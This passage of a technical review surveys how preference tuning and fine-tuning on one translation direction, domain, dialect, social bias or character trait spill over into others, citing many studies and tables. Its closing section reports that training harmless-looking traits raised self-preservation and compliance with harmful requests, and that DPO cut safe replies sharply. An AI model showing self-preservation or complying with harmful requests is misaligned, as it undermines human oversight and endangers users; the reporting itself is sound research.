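| Trained | 76.9 (97.9%) | 81.4 (96.7%) | 81.7 (97.5%) |
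| New source, such as Japanese into English | 81.1 (97.9%) | 82.8 (98.4%) | 82.9 (98.5%) |
| New target, such as English into Japanese | 71.8 (93.5%) | 79.6 (94.1%) | 80.3 (95.1%) |
| New combination, such as German into Czech | 63.8 (85.1%) | 57.2 (22.1%) | 70.9 (82.0%) |

Translation improved in directions that included a completely new language, but collapsed for new combinations of the languages used in training. Liu and Niehues explain that German input was always paired with English output during training, so the model learned to answer German with English. When they wrote the training instructions in the output language, most answers were in the right language and quality rose above its original level. The model could still translate German into Czech, but it had stopped doing so when asked in English.

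Losses also grew with the amount of training data. With 12,000 sentence pairs per language pair from the large dataset, scores barely changed. With 120,000 they began to fall, especially for new target languages, and with 1.2 million the losses were severe. Larger models showed less forgetting. LoRA caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, although earlier work on code and maths had found that it causes less.

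The losses were worst in M2M-124, a family of dedicated translation models that use a special token instead of an instruction to set the output language. On the full large dataset, some of their untrained directions fell to nearly zero on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. To test whether the tokens were responsible, Liu and Niehues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B with instructions and with tokens. Its average COMET score for new target languages rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with instructions but fell to 60.9 with tokens. BLEU fell from 8.0 to 6.8 with instructions and to 5.2 with tokens, so instructions reduced the damage but did not clearly prevent it.

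Because both datasets cover translation into and out of English, the study never tests the reverse of a direction trained alone.

### When the reverse direction gets worse despite being trained

Including the reverse direction does not guarantee that it will improve. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *NiuTrans.LMT*, used SFT to train models to translate between English or Chinese and dozens of other languages. Much of their data came from collections in which the same sentences appear in every language. These are the COMET scores of Qwen3 4B for languages with a medium amount of data:

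| Direction | Before SFT | All reverse examples | 5% of reverse examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into others | 79.68 | 86.71 | 86.72 |
| Chinese into others | 76.21 | 83.58 | 83.67 |
| Others into English | 86.09 | 80.00 | 87.67 |
| Others into Chinese | 84.55 | 72.18 | 85.87 |

When trained on all the reverse examples, the model wrote fluent English and Chinese that did not match the source. Luo and colleagues attribute this failure to repetition. One English sentence was the correct answer to dozens of different inputs, so the model could learn the sentence and ignore the input. Two results support this explanation. The failure did not occur when the reverse examples came from separate texts, and it got worse as the researchers added languages. The same failure appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

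They also varied the share of reverse examples from the shared sentences between 0 and 100%. At 0%, that data trains the model to translate only from English and Chinese, which is the closest SFT has come to a one-way experiment. Scores in the reverse directions peaked at about 5%.

After SFT and further steps, GRPO with COMET as the reward raised the 4B model's scores in every group of directions, by 0.45 to 0.91 points. The average gain was about the same into English and Chinese (0.64) as out of them (0.61). GRPO reused the SFT prompts, so if reverse examples were still scarce, some of the reverse gain may come from transfer. But COMET was also the evaluation metric, which probably inflates all of these gains.

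A reward can also affect two directions differently. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train on 13,130 examples of translation between English and Chinese, in both directions. With BLEU as the reward, the 7B model's BLEU score rose in both directions. Its score on COMETKiwi, which judges a translation against the source without a reference, rose by 1.2 points into Chinese but fell by 2.9 into English. With COMETKiwi as the reward, the COMETKiwi score rose in both directions. Feng and colleagues also report good generalisation to three untrained directions (English into Japanese, German into English and German into Chinese), but none of these is the reverse of a direction trained alone.

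### Preference pairs in both directions

MT-Pref, the main early preference dataset for translation, also covers both directions. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*. They used about 1,000 source sentences for each of 18 directions, into and out of English for nine languages. Up to six systems translated each sentence. The best translation according to two versions of XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, became the chosen answer, and the worst became the rejected one.

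The researchers trained TowerInstruct 7B, a translation model, with several methods. One was contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which resembles DPO but drops the reference model and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

On the WMT23 benchmark, CPO raised COMET scores by an average of 0.73 points for translation out of English and 0.37 points for translation into English. The training data included every direction tested, so neither gain is evidence of transfer to an untrained direction.

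In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also trained and tested on the same directions, into and out of English for Chinese, German and Japanese. Their results with ordinary CPO on GemmaX2 9B, another translation model, cast doubt on the idea that preference tuning generally helps translation out of English more than translation into it. The table shows the gains in both studies, first out of English and then into English.

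| Other language | Agrawal and colleagues, COMET | Agrawal and colleagues, XCOMET | Wang and colleagues, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.91 |
| Chinese | 0.76 / 0.64 | 1.21 / 1.68 | 0.69 / 1.29 |
| Russian | 0.77 / 0.27 | 1.22 / 0.65 | – |
| Japanese | – | – | 2.34 / 3.01 |

In the study by Wang and colleagues, translation into English gained more for all three languages. In MT-Pref, which direction gained more for Chinese depends on the metric. The two studies used different base models and sizes of XCOMET, so we can't tell from the table why the patterns differ.

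In MT-Pref, improvements in translation into English levelled off at 400 examples per direction, while translation out of English kept improving up to 1,000. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had seen less non-English text in its original training and so had more to learn.

Plain DPO, without an SFT stage or an SFT term, lowered English-to-Chinese COMET from 84.98 to 84.64 and chrF by 4.3 points. It raised Chinese-to-English COMET from 80.15 to 80.60 and chrF by 0.3 points. XCOMET did not fall for English-to-Chinese, so those translations may have moved away from the reference wording without getting much worse.

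### A model trained only from English into Slovene

Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, trained in only one direction, English to Slovene. They tuned GaMS-9B-Instruct, a general Slovene assistant, using DPO with a LoRA adapter on about 35,000 pairs of Slovene translations of English articles. In 55% of the pairs, the chosen translation had a clearly higher score on a version of COMET. The other pairs targeted obvious faults: answers in the wrong language (22%), unwanted openings such as "Slovene translation:" (20%) and translations cut short (3%).

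On new Wikipedia and news articles, outputs in the wrong language fell from 9.5% to 0.6%, and truncated outputs fell from 3.5% to 0.2%. On articles that all three models translated without these errors, the COMET score rose from 0.698 to 0.735, out of a maximum of 1. The gain on a public test of single sentences was much smaller, with chrF rising from 0.593 to 0.597. This may be because the original model made fewer of these errors on short texts.

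Vajda and colleagues did not test the tuned model on Slovene-to-English translation or any other task. The paper once describes the public test as Slovene-to-English, but the task is English into Slovene. There is particular reason to check for side effects because the wrong-language pairs always reward Slovene output. The tuned model might answer in Slovene when asked to translate into English or when asked an ordinary question in English.

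### Translation quality and general chat

Specialising in translation can also weaken a model's general abilities. In *TOWER+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) compared translation models with general ones and built a family of models meant to do both jobs. The chat column below shows the win rate against Qwen2.5 72B on open-ended questions in five languages, judged by Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction column shows the percentage of automatically checkable instructions that the model followed. The translation column shows the XCOMET score for translation from English into seven well-resourced languages.

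| Model | Chat | Instructions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.38 | 66.86 | 81.93 |
| GemmaX2 9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 84.26 |
| Tower+ 9B | 33.47 | 83.84 | 86.25 |
| Tower-v2 70B | 4.01 | 51.22 | 86.40 |
| Tower+ 72B | 54.52 | 89.02 | 86.68 |

GemmaX2 translates better than the general Gemma 2 but is almost useless for chat. Tower+ 9B, built on Gemma 2, beats both on all three measures. Tower-v2 and Tower+ 72B are harder to compare because they differ in both base model and training. On a wider set of 15 languages, Tower+ 72B was slightly worse at translation than Tower-v2 (83.29 against 83.88), which Rei and colleagues attribute to its Qwen base.

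ALMA-13B-R, which was tuned with CPO for translation, won only 0.2% of the chat comparisons. This does not show that preference tuning caused the loss of chat ability, because the model's earlier instruction tuning was also on translation alone. In a test of translation under formatting and terminology rules, Rei and colleagues had to remove the rules to get any translations from ALMA-13B-R or GemmaX2.

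Tower+ training had four stages, and the researchers measured their effects on Gemma 2 9B. Further pretraining, mostly on multilingual and translated text, raised translation scores by 3.3 points across all languages but made chat worse. SFT then used 1.3 million examples, only about 22% of them translation tasks. The preference stage used weighted preference optimization (WPO), a method related to DPO that gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to produce. This stage improved translation, chat and instruction following. The researchers also tried DPO, which improved translation little or not at all over SFT.

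The final GRPO stage improved only instruction following, and that gain disappeared after the team removed badly written prompts from the data.

WPO probably avoided a trade-off between translation and chat because its preference pairs covered both. They included general questions, translations corrected by professional linguists and translations ranked by automatic metrics. The result shows that one preference stage can improve translation and chat together, but it does not show whether preference tuning on translation alone would preserve chat ability.

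### The missing one-way experiment

No published study appears to preference-tune a model in one translation direction and then test the reverse. Three reinforcement-learning papers come close. *PAMT* (2026) covers German into English but not English into German, and tests generalisation on 59 other languages. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) trains on 22 directions and tests new varieties of Romansh, but only into German. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains both directions at once by having a model translate English into another language and back, and rewarding it when the result resembles the original.

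A small experiment could settle the question. The developer would take a general instruction-following model, collect a few thousand preference pairs for English into German only, and train with DPO plus an SFT term. A control model would train on the same prompts and answers with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random. Besides English into German, both models and the original would take four tests:

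| Test | Main question |
|---|---|
| German into English | Does better matching of meaning carry over to the reverse direction? |
| English into French | Does translation from English improve, or does the model write German? |
| Ordinary questions in English | Does the model still answer in English, without translating the question? |
| Ordinary questions in German | Does its German become better, or more like translated text? |

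English-to-French translation may be at more risk in this experiment than English-to-Japanese translation was in the study by Liu and Niehues. Their models were trained to translate English into several languages, and Liu and Niehues think this kept English input from becoming a cue for one particular output language. Here, English input would always be paired with German output.

The test sentences must be new, because a model tested on reversed training pairs could score well by remembering the text. The metric used to score the translations should also differ from the one used to choose the training pairs. Gains in the earlier studies were often below one point, so the test should detect a change of about 0.5 points. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 5 points across sentences, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5-point change requires $(2.8 \times 5 / 0.5)^2 = 784$ sentences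 per direction.

With a larger budget, the developer could train one model on pairs that differ only in faithfulness to the source and another on pairs that differ only in the quality of the German. If the argument from Bayes' rule holds for real models, the first model should improve more at translating German into English.

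## Effects on other tasks, writing styles and social groups

Preference tuning also has side effects within a single language, some of them helpful. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, found a helpful one in word definitions. When a model is asked for a simple definition of a word with several meanings, it often gives just one. For example, GPT-4o mini described only the animal when asked to define "bat" in simple language. The researchers counted an answer as complete if it covered all the word's main meanings in the WordNet dictionary database, mentioned that there were others, or asked which one the user meant.

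They then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on 116 pairs covering 63 words. Every prompt asked for a definition in simple language, and the chosen answer was more complete than Llama's own. The test used 98 other words and three kinds of request:

| Request | Complete before | Complete after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple definition (trained) | 50.0% | 75.5% | +25.5 points |
| Ordinary definition | 79.6% | 90.8% | +11.2 points |
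| Explanation for a five-year-old | 5.1% | 19.4% | +14.3 points |

The gains on the two untrained requests are small, at 11 and 14 words, but unlikely to be due to chance. For ordinary definitions, at most 20 words can have improved and 9 worsened, so McNemar's statistic is at least 121/29 = 4.2, just above the significance threshold of 3.84. For the child-level explanations, it is at least 196/24 = 8.2.

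The judge was GPT-4o mini. One of the researchers labelled 450 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with 93% of the labels for whether an answer gave one meaning or several, but with only 86% of the labels for whether it mentioned other meanings or asked for context. The lower agreement matters because these remarks account for most of the gain on the trained request. After tuning, 36 more of the simple definitions contained such a remark, but only 2 more listed every meaning. On the untrained requests, the number of answers that listed every meaning rose more, by 10 for ordinary definitions and by 8 for child-level ones.

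The tuning also made simple definitions harder to read by about one US school grade, and the tuned model often answered in English when asked in another language. Ellinger and colleagues did not test words with a single meaning, for which the tuned model might warn about meanings that don't exist. For child-level explanations, adding a reminder to the prompt that words can have several meanings worked better than DPO. With this reminder, the untuned model gave complete answers for 39.9% of a larger set of words.

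### Moving to a new domain

In the definition experiment, the task stayed much the same and only the requested style changed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested larger changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B on preferences from a source domain and then tested them in a target domain:

| Task | Source domain | Target domain |
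|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail news articles |
| Helpful answers | Engineering questions | Cooking questions |
| Safe answers | Cybercrime | Violence and physical harm |

They compared SFT with five preference-tuning methods. DPO, ORPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learn from a fixed set of answers. KTO doesn't need pairs, because each answer has its own label of good or bad. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method like GRPO. For summaries and helpful answers, GPT-5 nano judged how often the model's output beat a human-written one. These are Llama's win rates for summaries:

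| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| SFT, then DPO on Reddit | 89.87% | 58.09% |
| SFT, then GRPO on Reddit | 62.57% | 58.78% |
| SFT, then PPO on Reddit | 44.30% | 59.69% |
| SFT on Reddit and news, then DPO on Reddit | 87.72% | 68.50% |

DPO on Reddit posts also improved news summaries, by 22 points over SFT alone. It improved Reddit summaries even more, which left a gap of 32 points between the domains. GRPO did equally well on news, but its gap was only 4 points because it gained little on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues favour GRPO because they see DPO's larger gap as a sign that it specialises too much in the source domain, but on win rates alone a developer would still choose DPO. PPO did slightly better than both on news but lost 15 points on Reddit, the domain it was trained on.

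The SFT stage affected transfer more than the choice between these three methods. When the researchers skipped it and applied DPO directly to the base model, the win rate was 85.17% on Reddit but only 38.29% on news. Adding news summaries to the SFT data raised the news win rate to 68.50%, even though all the preference pairs came from Reddit.

Preference tuning on engineering questions made OLMo-3 7B worse at cooking questions. After SFT on both domains, the model beat the human answer on cooking questions 66.16% of the time, and DPO on engineering questions lowered this to 57.40%. Its win rate on engineering questions also fell, from 62.33% to 59.07%, so DPO worked poorly for this model in general, but the loss was larger on cooking questions, which DPO did not train on. Llama lost only 1.9 points on cooking questions in the same setup.

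Win rates can also fail to reflect a change of style. When asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the meat, the Llama model tuned on engineering answers wrote mostly about dripping fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. The standard judge counted such answers as helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong kind of expert voice, this model's win rate on cooking questions fell from 61.45% to 57.62%.

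### Better scores and less variety

A developer without preference data for the new domain can have a larger model generate it, a method Karouzos and colleagues call pseudo-labelling. This teacher model answers prompts from the target domain, and its answers serve as the chosen responses, with human-written answers as the rejected ones. SFT and DPO on such data raised Llama's win rate on news to 78.50%. SFT alone on the teacher's summaries reached 83.37%, so adding DPO lowered the win rate by about 5 points. With a tenth of the data, the win rate was slightly lower for DPO (77.08%) and slightly higher for SFT alone (83.68%).

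Most of the benefit came from the domain of the data rather than the teacher's skill. When the teacher summarised Reddit posts instead, SFT and DPO reached a 62.88% win rate on news, 4.8 points more than with the original Reddit data. Having the teacher summarise news articles added another 15.6 points. These win rates probably overstate the method's benefit, because training teaches the model to prefer a language model's summary to a human one, and another language model then judges whether the result beats a human summary.

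The summaries also became much more alike. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and scored their diversity in meaning as one minus the average cosine similarity between them, so a higher score means more variety. After training on Reddit, the score was 0.46 with SFT and 0.24 with DPO. With pseudo-labelled news data, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the methods that learn from fixed answers, but only to 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO.

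The summaries were similar even across topics. Those of articles on food fads, a Greek island and football technology all opened with "The article discusses" and continued in the same pattern. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed this pattern, compared with 0.2% for the model tuned on Reddit. The model probably copied the pattern from its teacher, whose rate was 10.5%. A judge that sees one summary at a time cannot detect this repetition. It may be tolerable in news summaries, but a developer of a creative-writing tool should measure variety before and after training.

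DPO could also undo SFT's gains on the safety task. After SFT on the teacher's answers, 95.64% of OLMo-3 7B's replies to prompts about violence were safe. Adding DPO on teacher-generated pairs lowered this to 63.14%, while KTO and ORPO stayed above 95%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between chosen and rejected answers overwrote the earlier training, but they did not test this.

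### Users who write in another dialect

Some effects of preference tuning depend on who is writing. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether models adapt to a user's dialect. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and used rules to convert them into other varieties. In one request, a sister "who keeps dragging me to the movies" becomes a sister "who keep dragging me" in the African American English (AAE) version.

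The researchers tracked ten models through the versions released at successive stages of training. By the final stage, the models answered almost everyone in Standard English. For OLMo-2 7B, the researchers measured how much the replies adopted the user's British spelling. A score of 1 means that replies to British and American users differ as much as the requests do. The score fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. For AAE, the score was at most 0.022 even in the base model. It had so little room to fall that it is hard to tell from the replies whether DPO made the model less likely to match AAE.

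Probabilities can show this. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, let

$$u(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the change in log probability per token during the DPO stage. Each reply has a version with AAE features, $y_A$, and a Standard English version, $y_S$, with the same content. The two versions of the request are $x_A$ and $x_S$. Kou and colleagues define a matching bonus:

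$$\big[u(x_A, y_A) - u(x_A, y_S)\big] - \big[u(x_S, y_A) - u(x_S, y_S)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how far DPO favoured the AAE reply when the user wrote in AAE, and the second measures the same when the user wrote in Standard English. If DPO made AAE replies less likely by the same amount for everyone, the brackets would cancel. A negative bonus means DPO moved the model away from matching the AAE user in particular.

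The bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten lineages and positive only in OLMo-2 32B (+0.020 per token). In OLMo-2 7B it was −0.018 per token, with an interval from −0.024 to −0.012. This adds up to −1.8 over a 100-token reply, so DPO multiplied the odds of an AAE reply by a factor about six times smaller for the AAE user than for the Standard English user ($e^{1.8} \approx 6$). For British and Australian spelling, nine of the ten lineages showed no detectable penalty.

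Kou and colleagues also compared the varieties directly. After adjusting for the length of each reply and its probability before DPO, they found that all ten updates favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. This result is less secure because they added the test after registering their analysis plan, and the planned test found a clear difference in only two lineages. The added test also compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so it can't show that social prestige caused the difference.

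The problem was not specific to DPO or narrow training. In OLMo-2 7B, the SFT stage had a similar matching bonus for AAE (−0.015). The DPO data covered general chat. In the two preference datasets that the researchers describe in most detail, fewer than 1% of the prompts contained recognisable features of AAE or Singlish. The models also kept much of their ability to write AAE. When asked to reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2 7B produced AAE features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with 1% by default.

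To test what preference data can change, the researchers repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2 1B with extra pairs in which the chosen reply was an AAE or Singlish version of the rejected one. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no clear effect on dialect features left out of the training. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the model used more of these features in all four runs. But it also began to use dialect with people who wrote in Standard English, adding between 0.10 and 1.06 dialect features per 100 words. In one run, its Singlish replies contained more than nine times as many of the trained features as the user's own text.

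The unwanted dialect almost disappeared when Kou and colleagues used a more balanced set of preference pairs. Some pairs favoured a Standard English reply for Standard English users, and others rejected exaggerated dialect. The balanced set also produced a larger gain in matching. However, the method met only two of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance and had little effect on Qwen3 8B. Kou and colleagues leave speakers of each variety to decide whether a model should reply in that variety at all.

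### Training on gender and testing other groups

Paraschou and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reducing one social bias with DPO affects others. They used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes: age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status.

Half of the questions are ambiguous, meaning that the text does not contain the answer. In one, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher. The question is who is a good preschool teacher, and the correct answer is "Not answerable". The unambiguous version adds that the man has more experience and that the woman has many bad reviews. The correct answer is then the male teacher, and a model that still does not choose a teacher is wrong.

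The researchers trained adapters for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 of the gender questions. Each question has one correct and two wrong options, so it yields two preference pairs, or 7,694 in all. They trained for one pass through the data with $\beta = 0.1$, then tested the models on 961 other gender questions and on all the questions about the other attributes. They treated questions about transgender people as a separate group and kept them out of the training data.

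Average accuracy rose by 14.5 points in Mistral, 7.6 in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen. These averages include the gender questions, some of which were used in training. The next table also gives the average gains for the nine other groups, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | All groups, as reported | Other groups | Other groups, ambiguous | Other groups, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +14.5 | +13.0 | +1.1 | +25.3 |
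| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.6 | +5.9 | +0.3 | +11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.7 | +3.6 | +2.1 | +5.0 |

(Two of Qwen's original scores on ambiguous questions conflict with its overall scores and seem to be in the wrong rows. The table uses the values that the overall scores imply.)

Most of the improvement on other groups came from unambiguous questions. The training mainly made the models better at giving an answer when the text supports one. On ambiguous questions the average hardly moved in Mistral and Llama, and for physical appearance accuracy fell in all three models:

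| Model | Ambiguous | Unambiguous | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.77% → 77.75% | 47.33% → 72.46% | 68.66% → 75.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.60% → 43.26% | 67.95% → 88.20% | 62.76% → 65.74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.07% → 85.66% | 66.88% → 75.63% | 77.47% → 80.65% |

The overall score hides these losses because it weights the two kinds of question about equally. In Llama, a loss of 14.3 points on one kind and a gain of 20.3 on the other average out to a gain of 3.

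All three losses had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after correcting for 27 tests (nine groups in three models). Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (p = 0.003) and 4.0 on those about disability (p = 0.011), but neither result would remain significant after that correction. Even the p-values for physical appearance may be too small, because BBQ includes several versions of the same scenario, so its questions are not independent. This matters most for Qwen, whose loss amounts to 19 questions.

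### Did the models become more biased?

Paraschou and colleagues call these losses bias spillover, but they measure accuracy, and a model can make more mistakes without becoming more prejudiced. Llama answered about 334 of the 788 ambiguous questions about physical appearance incorrectly before training and 447 afterwards. The model has become more biased if most of the 113 extra mistakes are stereotyped answers, but if they are evenly split between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, it has only started guessing too often. The published results don't show which happened. The rise in accuracy on unambiguous questions fits the second explanation at least as well, since a model that says "Not answerable" less often will do better on those questions and worse on ambiguous ones.

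Mistral also gave more valid answers after training, meaning replies with a single letter as instructed, which could distort its results. The number rose by between 4 and 11% depending on the group, while the other two models had given almost only valid answers from the start. The published figures are consistent only if accuracy is the share of valid answers that are correct, so answering more questions does not raise the score by itself, but it does change which questions count. Even if Mistral got every newly answered question right, this would explain only about 1.1 points of its 13.0-point gain on the other groups, assuming that questions with a valid answer before training still had one afterwards.

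A more serious problem is that the training and test questions come from the same benchmark. The researchers trained the models on pairs of answers, tested them with three options, and took their success as a sign that they had learned more than the format. But the kinds of scenario and question stayed the same, and an ambiguous scenario always has the same correct answer. Unambiguous scenarios are also longer, because they contain extra evidence. A model could learn to look for that evidence, or just to respond to the length of the text, without learning anything about gender.

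A control model trained on socially neutral subjects could separate the effect of the gender content from that of the format. Its training set would have the same number of pairs in the same layout, half of them ambiguous. A text might mention a red box and a blue box, with or without their weights, and ask which is heavier. If this model improved as much on age, race and religion as the gender-trained model did, the gains would come from the format or from better reading. If its accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance also fell, the gender content could not be the only cause of that drop. Testing both models on open-ended questions outside BBQ would show whether the gender training had reduced bias in ordinary answers.

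### Other ways of reducing bias

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, asked the same question about four methods, none of which is preference tuning:

- Logit steering removes a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations at one layer.
- Activation patching does the same at the last five layers.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes.
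- BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally likely.

They applied each method to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, profession, race and religion bias in separate runs, for a total of 160 runs. After each run they measured all four biases, which gave 160 results for the targeted bias and 480 for the others. This design is stronger than training on gender alone because it can show whether side effects depend on which bias is targeted.

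The test was StereoSet, which offers three continuations of a sentence. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", one continuation is the stereotype that he doesn't speak English, one contradicts the stereotype, and one is an irrelevant sentence about dogs. The language score $L$ is the percentage of items on which the model finds at least one of the two relevant continuations more probable than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score $S$ is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The main measure combines them:

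$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}$$

The targeted ICAT score improved significantly in 33 of 160 runs (20.6%), while the other scores worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 cases (31.5%). Even the targeted score fell on average in some categories, by 3.16 points for profession and 1.70 for race. Targeting race also lowered the profession score by an average of 3.20 points. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 45% for prompt debiasing, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. BiasEdit's figure may be too high because the method seems to have trained on some of the test items.

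Chand and colleagues' results show that side effects are common, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that every attempt to reduce a bias involves a trade-off, because some runs reduced both the targeted bias and others. The comparison of 20.6% with 31.5% is also incomplete without the share of untargeted scores that improved. The
paper also concludes that most runs significantly harmed overall performance, but the reported 31.5% is well short of a majority.

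A lower ICAT score need not mean more bias. A model with $L = 90$ and $S = 60$ scores 72. If its language score drops to 80 and its preference for stereotypes stays the same, it scores 64. Many of the runs also failed to reduce the bias they targeted, so their side effects don't show what side effects successful debiasing would have. The tests of average changes were also weak. The two 3-point losses on profession have p-values of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for the 16 combinations of target and measured bias. StereoSet has only 78 items on religion, so a single changed preference can move that score by about 2 points.

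The paper's title refers to Wolpert and Macready's theorem that a search algorithm that does better on one class of problems must do worse on another. The theorem doesn't imply that reducing a model's gender bias must increase its religious bias. Chand and colleagues more plausibly attribute side effects to overlap in how models represent these subjects. That could apply to DPO too, but the size and direction of the effects may differ. To find out, researchers could repeat the grid with DPO, training a separate copy of each model on each attribute and reporting coherence, accuracy and stereotyped mistakes separately.

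## Effects on character traits, and how well they can be predicted

The grid that Chand and colleagues used for four kinds of bias can also show how training on one character trait affects others. Hunter and colleagues built such grids for 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and care for the user, and tested several ways of predicting the entries. They did not include any DPO runs.

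### How the trait study worked

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers raised traits with SFT, GRPO, and two methods that leave the weights unchanged: a system prompt and eight examples in the prompt. SFT and GRPO both used LoRA adapters. SFT on the Qwen models took only six or seven updates, and GRPO took at most 15.

A judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, first decided whether an answer gave any evidence about a trait and then scored the trait from 0 to 100. Each trait had at least 100 test questions. When a second judge rescored 1,200 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the first judge's. To keep the tests from overlapping, Hunter and colleagues scored the example answers for each trait on all the other traits, and rewrote or replaced questions that mixed several traits.

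The study excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait had barely risen. SFT did not make either instruction-tuned model more agreeable or more caring towards users, perhaps because both models already scored high on these traits. The study therefore gives little evidence about the side effects of training a chat model to be kinder.

The baseline for each run is the same model before the change. The spillover from a target trait $A$ to another trait $B$ is

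$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{after}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{before}}}{\sigma_B}, \qquad \ell = \log \frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{s + 0.5}{101}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for trait $B$ on one answer, the bars denote averages over the test questions, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of $\ell$ across the model and its altered versions. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 97 adds 1.17 to $\ell$, while a rise from 50 to 70 adds only 0.84. If $\sigma_B$ is 2, these are spillovers of 0.59 and 0.42.

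### Reading a spillover matrix

The results for one model and one method form a matrix, with a row for each trained trait and a column for each measured trait. This small example uses invented numbers:

| Trained trait | Warmth | Flattery | Boldness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Flattery | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Boldness | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Humour | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

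The diagonal shows how much each run raised its own target. Warmth training also raised flattery by 0.6 (first row). But flattery rose in every run, so some of that 0.6 is probably drift.

In the real matrices, the average side effect was about a quarter as large as the effect on the target, and runs that raised their target more also had larger side effects. Several harmless-looking targets raised worrying traits in all three models after SFT. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and training for rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57.

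Drift accounts for part of this. In Qwen3.5-9B, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 0.56 across the SFT runs, whatever their target. Repeating the runs would probably give somewhat smaller effects, because the researchers ran each combination only once and these are the largest of many entries.

### What each predictor needs and how well it does

Suppose a developer wants to forecast how warmth training affects flattery in the example. The drift forecast is the average effect of the other runs, here boldness and humour, on flattery, which is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The mirrored forecast is the effect of flattery training on warmth, which is 0.4. The developer could also train another model for warmth on the same data and measure its flattery.

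Hunter and colleagues compared such forecasts with the actual SFT spillovers by rank correlation, pooling all the off-diagonal entries:

| Predictor | What the developer needs | Correlation | Largest increases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on other models | The planned training, run on other models with the same data | 0.71 | 62% |
| System prompt | A prompt asking the same model to show the trait | 0.58 | 54% |
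| Drift | SFT runs on the same model towards many other traits | 0.58 | 54% |
| GRPO | A GRPO run on the same model for the same trait | 0.42 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | A description of the experiment and the tests | 0.35 | 41% |
| Neutral training | SFT on data that targets no trait | 0.34 | 41% |
| Human psychology | Published correlations between human traits | 0.32 | 40% |
| The model's own forecast | Questions to the model before training | 0.24 | 36% |
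| Mirrored measurement | An SFT run towards the trait of concern | 0.18 | 33% |

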